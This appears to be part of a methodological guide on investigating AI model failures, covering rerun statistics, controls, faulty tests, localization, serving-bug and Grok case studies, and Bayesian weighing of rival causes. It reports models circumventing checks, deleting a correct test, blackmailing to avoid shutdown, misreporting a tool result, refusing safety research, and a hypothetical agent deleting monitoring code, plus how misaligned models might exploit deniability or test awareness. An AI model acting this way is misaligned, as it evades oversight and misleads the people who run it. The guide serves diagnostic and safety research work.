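A single rerun may not reproduce the failure, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. In one experiment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a file to a software project, but an automatic check blocked the change until someone fixed a large number of existing errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi got around the check without fixing them all, which violated its instructions. At that rate, an investigator who reran the task ten times would have about a 25% chance of never seeing the behavior (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The investigator would need 22 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

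Estimating the rate takes many more. Suppose a behavior appears in 13 of 100 runs. The standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to vary by chance, is

√(0.13 × 0.87 / 100) ≈ 0.034.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 6% to 20%. If investigators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for low rates, gives 8% to 21%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

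The simple formula fails when a behavior never appears in 100 runs, because it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certainly zero. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with 100 clean runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. The test therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of clean runs. A behavior that occurs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

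These calculations apply only to the conditions tested. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in puzzle environments, but that most of the cheating stopped when it played against a human. AISI found no sabotage when it gave three Claude models safety research tasks, but warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. More runs of the same scenarios would not show whether the tested models behave this way.

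### Controls

To estimate how much the suspicious feature contributes, the team needs to compare the behavior's rate under the original prompt with its rate under a control prompt that lacks the feature. Suppose the behavior appears in 13 of 100 runs with the feature and 6 of 100 without it. The difference is 7 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15, so the feature may have no effect. The team needs more runs before it attributes the behavior to the feature. Later, resampling from different points in the transcript can help show which step mattered.

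Running a control model can show that the test is partly at fault. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents complete tasks by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The system prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

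Transluce concludes that the time limit probably explains the lower score. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding the tasks with timeouts probably also excludes many of the longest ones. Rerunning those tasks with more time, or with the limit stated in the prompt, would test the explanation more directly.

Teams should also run a case whose correct result they know. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a study of AI-written programs for graphics chips, reports ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, each of which produced a confident but wrong conclusion. One check reported "100% cheated" when it had tested nothing. Two of the errors hid real results. Four of the ten were exposed by running the whole process on a handwritten program that was known to work.

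### When the test is at fault

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade answers to physics benchmarks and sorted the apparent failures into three groups. In a model error, the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is correct but the grader rejects it, often because the model wrote the formula in a form that differs from the reference answer but is equivalent to it. In a benchmark error, the question is defective or the reference answer is wrong.

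In November 2026, NVIDIA released AutoFA, an open-source tool that helps sort failures by cause. It first assigns each failure to a category from a fixed list. These categories can be too broad to help. On one visual benchmark, 89% of failures fell under "observation failure", which means little more than "the model misread the picture". So AutoFA also has a coding agent read the records, look for recurring patterns and write a small program to detect each one.

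According to Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcement, 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks came from defects in the task or the grader. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, wrong reference answers accounted for 11% of failures.

These figures are estimates, since AutoFA's sorting can be wrong. Barlark reports that the patterns AutoFA described matched the model's actual behavior in 78% to 90% of the cases reviewed, compared with 60% to 69% for a simpler method. The two methods tied when NVIDIA pooled all four benchmarks. *AutoFA* (2026), a Korean-language introduction to the tool, notes that NVIDIA chose both the data and the judge for its comparison, which covered 4,110 failures by one of its own models.

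The same introduction discusses a sample report on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The judge attributed 62 failures to a grader that had rejected correct answers, and all 62 came from ten problems. A few badly graded problems can produce many apparent failures, and rerunning them only adds more. Investigators should count the distinct problems as well as the failed runs.

Most of the failures that AutoFA sorted were still the model's fault. One CharXiv question asked which line on a chart stayed above the others. In all three attempts, the model correctly worked out that none did, then reasoned that the answer to such questions is usually a line and named the yellow one. In a coding task, GLM-5.3 wrote a correct test of its own work, invented a rule that made the test seem wrong, and deleted it. Summarizing this as "the agent destroyed the evidence" would be misleading because it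 leaves out the mistaken rule. Kimi K3 invented the same rule on the same task, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to GLM-5.3. The wording of the task may have encouraged the mistake, or both models may have learned the same habit.

An impossible task can make a model look disobedient or deceptive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool, which was broken. The model used other means, which looked like deliberate deception. The behavior disappeared when the instructions included what to do if the tool failed.

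Investigators can also be too quick to blame the test. *Verifying the Verifiers* had AI judges decide whether coding agents' failures came from the agent or from a defective task. The best judge, which could run code and tests, scored 0.833 out of 1 for agreement with human reviewers. Weaker judges too often blamed the task and made up plausible defenses of the agent. A developer that relied on them might discard sound tests and leave the model's faults unfixed.

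A vote among several AI judges may not solve this, because they may all make the same mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording a judge's verdict as a proposal. A named person should then decide whether to accept it if doing so would remove a test item, alter a reported result or change the repair.

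## Deciding where to look first

Once investigators can reproduce a failure and have ruled out a faulty test, they have five levels to search but seldom enough time for all of them. Neurologists have a similar problem because disease can affect anything from the brain to the muscles, and they use localization to narrow the search.

### Localization in neurology

Freedman (2025), in *Approach to the Neurologic Patient*, describes the usual order of diagnosis. The doctor first uses the patient's history and a physical examination to locate the lesion, or damaged spot, then identifies the kind of process at work there, lists the possible diseases, and chooses tests. Van Stavern (2022), in *How to Talk Like a Neurologist*, likewise has students consider the time course only after the location. This order dates back to at least 1892, when a review of the physician Christian Herter's manual *The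 Diagnosis of Diseases of the Nervous System* praised it for teaching readers to locate a lesion before determining its nature, instead of going through the diseases in turn.

Sensory symptoms can help doctors locate the cause of weakness. According to Taming the SRU's *The Approach to Neuromuscular Weakness*, widespread weakness with pain or numbness usually comes from the nerves or their roots. Without those symptoms, the fault is more likely in the muscles, their junctions with the nerves, or the spinal cord cells that control them.

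*Systematic Localisation Based on History and Clinical Examination* (Samsudin, Manokaran et al., 2024) applies the same reasoning to foot drop, in which a patient can't lift the front of the foot. Suppose the top of her foot and the outside of her lower leg are also numb. The doctor asks her to turn the ankle outward, then inward. Different nerves control the two movements, so if only the outward turn is weak, the damage is probably in the common peroneal nerve, which passes the outside of the knee. If both are weak, the damage is likely at a nerve root in the lower back. The doctor looks to the history for a likely cause only after locating the damage. If a patient with peroneal nerve damage has recently lost a lot of weight and often crosses her legs, she has probably been squeezing the nerve.

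This order protects against incidental findings. A scan of the same patient's spine might show a worn disc, and a doctor who began with the scan could easily blame it. A speaker in a MedLink discussion explains that doctors have to know how to localize before they can judge whether something on a scan is relevant. People investigating models have the same problem with odd lines in system prompts and ugly documents in training data, which are easy to find but may have nothing to do with the failure.

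There is less evidence that doctors localize accurately from signs alone. Beste, Dratsch and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-Only Localization of Brainstem Ischemia Using Large Language Models Versus Neurologists*, gave three neurologists the written symptoms of 109 patients with brainstem strokes and asked them to choose among six sites. The neurologists were right in 32% to 37% of cases, and the best language models in 56%. Always choosing the most common site would have been right in 38%. The test was hard because the brainstem has many pathways in a small space and the neurologists couldn't examine the patients. For the lower back, *Assessment of nerve involvement in the lumbar spine* found that examinations and patients' drawings of their pain agreed with MRI scans 54% to 83% of the time.

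Scans have largely replaced the neurological examination for locating strokes, tumors and multiple sclerosis, according to *Training of neurologists for the 21st century*. Locating a lesion doesn't guarantee finding its cause. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* tested a medical language model that could often locate the lesion but fully diagnosed only 3 of 25 cases.

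The main reasons to borrow localization are therefore its logic and investigators' ability to change one part of a system at a time.

### A first pass over the five levels

The tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they need, starting with the least. Each changes one thing and compares how often the failure occurs before and after, with enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. The base model is the model after pretraining but before post-training.

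| Test | Result | Level it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model without its system prompt | The failure disappears | Prompt and situation |
| Run the same prompt on an unrelated model | The other model fails too | Prompt and situation |
| Run the same weights and prompt on other servers | The failure disappears | Serving software and tools |
| Run the base model | The failure is already there | Training data used in pretraining |
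| Run earlier checkpoints from post-training | The failure begins during one stage | Training objective or training data of that stage |
| Compare internal activations on similar prompts that do and don't set off the failure | Some activity differs consistently | Internal components |

The table can't show whether a post-training stage's objective or its data caused the failure. Telling them apart requires closer study of the training itself. A difference in activations also doesn't prove that a component caused the failure.

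The server test can distinguish a fault in the serving software from one in the system prompt only if the prompt stays the same. When DeepSeek released R1, users noticed that it refused to criticize China's ruling party. CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently, and concludes that the surrounding system was filtering or rewriting the answers. But anyone who moves a model to new servers may also leave behind the company's system prompt, which could itself have caused the refusals.

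Testing the same prompt on an unrelated model can also mislead. If both models fail, the prompt is the most likely explanation, but both may have learned the same bad behavior from similar training data. If only the original model fails, the prompt may still be triggering a tendency that the other model lacks.

Base models continue text and haven't learned to answer requests, so the investigator has to rewrite the prompt as the beginning of a document, such as a conversation transcript. That change may itself affect the behavior.

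*Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should explain the difference between two versions of a model rather than study the faulty version alone. In its hypothetical example, a medical model recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before a change and 20% after it. Testing the checkpoints in between would show when the drop began. The paper also recommends a placebo control. This could be a copy of the model given some training that should not affect the behavior. Any training shifts a model a little, so a difference that also appears in the placebo copy is weak evidence that the suspected stage caused it.

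### When it started and whom it affects

Investigators can often narrow the search before running any of these tests by asking when the failure began. If a deployed model starts misbehaving and nobody has changed its weights, the cause must be a change in the software, the prompt or what people are sending it. The team can then check its record of recent changes. A failure that has been present since a release is more likely to come from training.

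Where failures cluster also helps narrow the search. Two products built on the same model share its weights but usually have different system prompts and tools, so a failure confined to one product is less likely to come from the weights. A failure confined to one region or cloud platform suggests a problem with the machines there. If a failure keeps affecting the same users across messages, the cause may be their settings, their saved history or the way the software assigns them to servers.

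*Neuro-Logic*, a tutorial for medical students, teaches a general version of this reasoning. Students list the nerve pathway behind each symptom and look for places where all the pathways run close together. Those who used it during a four-week neurology placement doubled their scores on a localization quiz. An engineer can do the same by recording the model version, server, product and prompt version behind each bad reply, then looking for what the bad replies have in common that the good ones don't.

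### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the serving software.

| Bug | When it was active | Models affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 until fixes that began on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts |
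| Output corruption | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained obvious errors |
| Token selection | August 26 until rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token |

The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Other people saw nothing wrong, and the reports seemed to contradict one another.

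A workaround had hidden the token selection bug for months. To choose each token, the software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally went missing and added the workaround. They later blamed a mismatch in numerical precision, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. That exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

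The three bugs masked one another in a looser sense. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An ordinary benchmark could have revealed little early on. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and the routing bug turns 0.8% of all its answers from right to wrong, its score falls by 0.8 percentage points. That drop is too small to notice because the standard error is about 1.3 points. If the benchmark ran only on correctly configured servers, the routing bug would not affect the score at all.

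Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company had no clear way to connect them with that day's server change.

Comparing the same model across platforms would have pointed toward Anthropic's own servers, given enough runs. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and two of the three bugs affected neither service. The third, misrouting, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A few comparisons might have missed the token selection bug, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

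Anthropic avoided the common mistake of ending an investigation once a cause is found. On September 9, it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two bugs but was still investigating. Three days later it added that one of them also affected Opus 3. Anthropic later built evaluations that could better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

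Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the complaints clustered by product, and Anthropic quickly established that the API, through which developers reach the models directly, was unaffected. The cause was three changes to the products built around the models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug deleted it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The third added instructions to the system prompt to keep answers short.

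The problems were still hard to find after the search narrowed to the products. Two unrelated internal experiments made the forgetfulness bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it. They found the prompt problem by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

### Grok's prompts

The misbehavior of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, was far easier to see. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the "white genocide" incident of May 2025, in which a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the genocide claim. The behavior stopped within a few hours.

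These facts already suggested that the prompt was the cause. The same narrow topic kept appearing whatever the user asked, and the behavior started and stopped too quickly for retraining to be a likely explanation. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised tighter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts. It did not say who made the change or exactly what they wrote.

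Grok's own explanation was that a "rogue employee" was responsible. This is poor evidence about the cause, because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt and may just be repeating what people were posting.

On July 8, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that fed into Grok had brought discarded instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The instructions remained active for 16 hours.

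xAI identified three responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results, a method called ablation. One line told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to favor engaging replies over its "core values" and to echo hateful posts from earlier in the same thread.

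The fault involved two levels, since a software update caused the change by altering the system prompt. Removing that prompt would have stopped the behavior, suggesting that the prompt was involved. To learn how the lines had got into the prompt, an investigator also needed the timing, which suggested the update was responsible.

The problem may have begun earlier, in Grok's training. In a July 12 post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political behavior through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised by the toxic replies, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text. Neither remark is a test of this explanation. Running the three lines on other companies'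 models would have been a start. If those models became blunt without becoming antisemitic, that would suggest Grok's training had contributed.

xAI supplied the accounts of both incidents, and it had reason to blame an unauthorized edit or outdated code rather than a flaw in its model. The incidents started and stopped abruptly, which supports xAI's claim about what changed but does not show how much the model's training contributed.

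### Where a first pass can go wrong

Grok's July failure illustrates the main limit of the table. Each test identifies a level that contributes to the failure, but other levels may contribute too. Removing a prompt can stop a behavior while leaving a tendency in the weights that another prompt could trigger. A behavior can also come from training even when the prompt is the obvious place to look. OpenAI's models developed a habit of frequently mentioning goblins through post-training, and a system prompt included an instruction not to mention them.

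Several faults at once are harder to handle. Loyola University Chicago's *A Syndrome-Based Clinical Approach for Clerkship Students* advises students to try to explain all of a patient's signs by a single lesion, and to consider several only if that fails. This is a sensible default, but in both of Anthropic's cases, engineers following it would have looked for one cause when there were three. Sorting the reports by symptom, model and starting date before looking for the fault's location would have helped. Thai characters in an English reply and a general loss of quality may have different causes, even if users report them in the same week. If a fix removes only some of the failures, the team should investigate the rest as a separate problem.

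The date when people notice a failure can also mislead. Complaints about Claude surged on August 29, more than three weeks after the routing bug began. An engineer who checked only that day's changes would have found a server change that made the bug about 20 times more common, but might have missed the bug itself. Reversing that change would have helped most affected users but left the bug in place.

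Starting with the easiest tests also biases the diagnosis toward causes that are easy to test. Anyone who controls a system prompt can remove it in minutes, but few people outside a company can run its base model or earlier checkpoints. A team that starts with the prompt will often find a trigger there and may stop before checking the training. A simple precaution is to list any levels nobody tested as "untested" in the report, so that readers don't assume the team ruled them out.

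## Listing rival causes and weighing the evidence

A first pass over the five levels usually leaves several possible explanations. For example, if an agent has deleted its monitoring code and the serving software was working, the agent may have misread a file name, followed a badly worded instruction or tried to escape oversight. To build a differential diagnosis, the investigator works out what each explanation predicts and looks for tests where the predictions differ.

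### Six common causes

| Cause | What it means | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The model has a fact wrong, such as what a file does. | Correcting the fact stops the behavior, even with the same instructions. |
| Ambiguous instructions | The prompt supports more than one reading. | Saying which instruction takes priority stops the behavior, and people who read the original prompt disagree about what it asks for. |
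| Belief that it is being tested | The model treats the situation as an exercise. | The rate changes with how artificial the setting looks, even when the task stays the same. |
| Learned shortcut | Training rewarded an easy route to a good result. | The rate rises with the amount of work an honest solution needs. |
| Overeagerness | The model oversteps its permissions to finish the user's task. | The model does extra work nobody requested and openly reports it. |
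| Deliberate violation | The model knows the user would object and acts anyway. | The model hides what it did, and misbehaves more when it seems to be unobserved. |

Some obvious tests can't distinguish between rival causes. For example, an order never to delete monitoring code would probably stop an agent whether it was confused, overeager or avoiding work, because models usually follow clear orders. A better test changes only what one cause depends on. To test for confusion, an investigator could add an accurate note about what the monitoring file does and leave the instructions unchanged.

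A model that believes it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that some Gemini models recognized which bad action a test was meant to detect and took it on purpose. Aditya and Gerson distinguish evaluation awareness, in which a model works out what a test measures and adjusts its behavior, from simulation awareness, in which it only notices that the setting seems artificial. In their funding-email test, the model behaved almost identically whether or not it said the situation looked like a test, so they concluded that it had only simulation awareness. The evidence is limited because the model made such remarks in fewer than 10% of runs and may have suspected a test in others without writing so.

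Investigators can list most of the rival causes with little effort. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought for possible causes and then changing the environment to test them. The post argues that investigators need readable reasoning to find these causes, since even with a tool that perfectly answered yes-or-no questions about a model, they would still have to work out what to ask.

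*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives some reason to think that telling possible causes apart is harder than coming up with them. It used published cases in which a tool for reading a model's internal activity had suggested why the model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. AI models that saw only a description of each behavior then guessed five causes for it. For every behavior and every guessing model, the tool's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, though guesses still miss the answer sometimes.

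### Mistakes and misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* follows Shah and colleagues in classing a harmful act as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "misalignment" for any behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended, including advice to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. Two investigators could therefore agree on what a model did and why, but disagree about whether it was misaligned. The narrower definition is more useful for diagnosis because it separates knowing violations from mistakes, and the two need different repairs.

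However, what a model knows can change partway through an action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a math problem in which a tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had overridden the tool's. Just after the model wrote the number, internal activity associated with deception appeared. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had come to recognize that its report was misleading. Writing 491 was a mistake by the post's definition, but leaving it uncorrected may have been misalignment.

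A model's account of what it knew isn't conclusive evidence. In one of Aditya and Gerson's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking called its reading of a secret file legitimate 80% of the time, but never when it judged the same run as an outsider.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Few results fit only one cause. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh results that fit several. For two causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is

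P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under A as under B. A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times as favorable to A, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

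In this invented example, an agent has deleted its monitoring code, and an investigator considers three possible causes. The agent may have thought the code was unused (mistake). It may have wanted to avoid fixing tedious errors that the monitor kept raising (laziness). Or it may have wanted to escape oversight (subversion).

The investigator asks the same model, in a new session, whether an agent in that position may delete the code. The model answers no, though a model that mistakenly believed the deletion was allowed would usually have answered yes. The investigator then reruns the task and lets the agent choose how much of its work a reviewer will see. The agent doesn't choose the narrow option that would hide the deletion.

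| | Mistake | Laziness | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of answering "no" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after that answer | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood of no cover-up | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Probability after both results | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

With three causes, the easiest method is to multiply each cause's probability by its likelihood and divide each product by the sum of all three. For a mistake, the first step is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.20 + 0.04) ≈ 0.23. Laziness ends as the most probable explanation, and the probability of subversion ends about the same as it started.

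### How much a result should count

The "no" answer more than doubled the probability of subversion but didn't help distinguish it from laziness. The answer was equally probable under both causes, so laziness remained five times as likely as subversion, and repeating the question wouldn't change that ratio.

Control tests can help separate rival causes. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized tests. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that recognition, misbehavior rose modestly in automated audits. It also rose, though by less, when they suppressed randomly chosen activity, so some of the increase probably came from disturbing the model at all. In a separate blackmail test, misbehavior rose slightly with the targeted suppression but not with random suppression, which is better evidence that recognizing tests affected the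 model's behavior.

The absence of a sign should count against a cause only to the extent that the test would have revealed the sign if that cause were present. In the invented example, a lazy agent would show no cover-up 95% of the time. A subversive agent would show none 40% of the time, perhaps because it recognized the test or misunderstood the options. Finding no cover-up therefore favors laziness over subversion by 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. If a subversive agent would have shown no cover-up 90% of the time, the same result would have lowered the probability of subversion only from 0.13 to 0.12.

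*If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked. The arithmetic partly supports this advice, though it can sound like an excuse for keeping a favorite theory. A cover-up would have had a probability of 0.6 under subversion and 0.05 under laziness, so finding one would have favored subversion by 12 to 1. Finding none favors laziness by only about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 to 0.4). A failed prediction is still evidence, but it can be much weaker evidence than a successful one from the same test.

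Tests that share a flaw provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the agent passes a second cover-up test. If the two results are independent, the probability of subversion falls from 0.06 to about 0.025. But if the agent passed the first test because the test looked artificial, and the second looks equally artificial, the agent will probably pass it for the same reason, so the probability should stay near 0.06. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between experiments, which is convincing only if the experiments wouldn't all fail in the same way.

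Real investigators seldom know these likelihoods, but they could estimate some by running a test on models whose reasons they already know. The post describes two versions of an agent that both send money to an email address one letter away from a friend's. One has a prompt telling it to divert the payment. The other is doing the task honestly, but researchers have replaced the friend's address with the wrong one everywhere it appears in the agent's context. The post suggests using the pair to see whether an investigation incriminates only the guilty version. Running a cover-up test many times on both would also show how often each appears innocent. The estimates would be rough, because an agent following orders to misbehave may not hide its actions as a misaligned one would.

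### Where the starting probabilities come from

In the invented example, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, or priors. If subversion starts at 0.01 and the other two causes keep the same proportions, its probability is still about 0.01 after the two test results. If it starts at 0.20, it rises to about 0.23. Colleagues who disagreed about the priors would therefore still disagree after the tests. Skipping the step of setting priors would be base-rate neglect.

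*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a benign explanation for each of its ten alarming behaviors, so they may look like a source for a prior. But "benign" can cover a wide range of explanations, as three of the ten show.

An automated auditor gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 fake articles saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The model took the articles for a prompt injection. The post says the model made up search results, but in the transcript that Anthropic published, it ignored the articles and answered from what it already knew, as though describing what it had found. Internal activity supported the prompt-injection explanation, but the same analysis also found activity associated with "holding back one's true thoughts". The model wrote 30 analyses of the transcript, and in 12 it acknowledged that the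 answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. Anthropic called it undesirable that the model seemed to treat its own behavior as concealment.

AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research, sometimes citing concern about involvement in their own training. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and attributed them to wording that resembled a jailbreak, which is an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules. For example, a long justification could make a user look suspicious. Rewording the requests often avoided the refusals, and internal activity suggested that the model classed the requests as harmful. The refusal rate fell from around 60% in the 4.5 models to 14% in Opus 4.6. Because this drop is between different models, it doesn't test whether wording caused the refusals.

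**Blackmail.** In a simulated company, models threatened to expose an employee's affair, apparently to avoid being shut down. The post reports that Hopman and colleagues cut the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing one instruction, which told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether self-preservation was the motive by resampling the chain of thought. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

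The blackmail evidence casts doubt on self-preservation as the motive, but it doesn't show that the blackmail was a mistake. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models in scenarios of this kind and reports that models acknowledged the ethical constraints and went ahead anyway. Under the post's definition, a model that acts knowing its user would object is misaligned, whatever its motive. The edit identified a strong trigger, but 18% of runs still ended in blackmail without it.

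The ten cases also don't provide a base rate, because they were chosen to support the post's argument. Estimating one would require counting every alarming behavior that researchers investigated, including cases they confirmed as misalignment and cases they never resolved. Work aimed at finding failures has the opposite bias. Anthropic, for instance, later found more harmful behavior by running models through simulated deployments designed to expose it.

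The methods may also favor benign explanations. In an analysis published by a reader of Aditya and Gerson's post, Claude pointed out that every investigation had ended in something less alarming than the original behavior. Claude questioned whether the tools detect scheming or only explain it away, and benign cases alone are not enough to tell.

A company would do better to estimate its priors from its own log of investigated incidents, including inconclusive ones. Until the log is long enough, investigators can run the calculation with a low prior and a high one. If the two results lead to different decisions, the investigators need a more informative test.

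### Checking early for the dangerous cause

An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain checks early for a heart attack, even when a strained muscle is more likely, because missing a heart attack can be fatal. Investigators of model misbehavior should likewise test early for a rare cause with serious consequences, but they shouldn't treat its seriousness as evidence that it is present. The test must also rarely miss the cause. The invented cover-up test misses 40% of subversive agents, so an agent that passes may still be subversive.

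Investigators may have to act before they are sure. Suppose that *p* is the probability of subversion, an unnecessary precaution costs *F*, and a miss costs *M*. If the precaution would prevent the harm, it is worth taking when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

At the example's final probability of 0.06, a precaution is justified only if a miss would be at least about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. Removing the agent's access to monitoring code during the investigation would probably meet that threshold, but withdrawing the model from every customer might not. The precaution must also work against the dangerous cause, and a simple filter on destructive commands might not.

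False alarms do harm beyond prompting unnecessary precautions. These investigations take a lot of labor, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a flood of false positives would make them infeasible. It adds that sensational claims about AI behavior make later, genuine cases less credible. But missing a real case can leave in place a model that later does something worse.

According to the post, a capable misaligned model is likely to act where it has plausible deniability, so its violations may look like ordinary mistakes. Examining incidents together may help tell the two apart, because honest errors should damage monitoring code about as often as other code that is equally easy to break. A series of apparent mistakes that mostly weaken oversight would deserve a new investigation, even if each one had a convincing innocent explanation.

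## Testing causes in the prompt and the situation

The prompt and the situation are the easiest level to experiment on, because anyone who can rerun a model can also change its prompt. A transcript can suggest a trigger but can't confirm it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that people commonly explain agents' failures by having a person or a model read finished transcripts and label each failure from a fixed list. One project labeled failures across more than 3,100 transcripts without restarting an agent partway through a task. Another derived 14 types of failure from 150 transcripts and reported that one type, failed verification, also appeared frequently in successful runs. Such a label may describe the failed runs without explaining why they failed. The paper argues that anyone who blames part of an agent's history should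 restart the same agent from the same saved state with only that part changed.

### The protocol

The practical advice that Aditya and Gerson draw from their own case studies fills in the two steps that *Model Incrimination* recommends, reading the chain of thought and then changing the environment:

1. Read many transcripts in full, including runs where the model behaved well. AI summaries help but are no substitute.
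2. List every cause that the chain of thought suggests.
3. Make a counterfactual edit for which two of the causes predict different results.
4. Read some of the new transcripts to check that the edit had the intended effect.
5. Use the leading explanation to predict what the model will do in a new situation, and test the prediction.
6. Resample to find the turn or sentence that made the behavior likely.
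7. Compare methods that would go wrong for different reasons.

Investigators usually go through some of these steps several times. Aditya and Gerson rarely got an edit right on the first try, because the model often interpreted it in a way they hadn't intended.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

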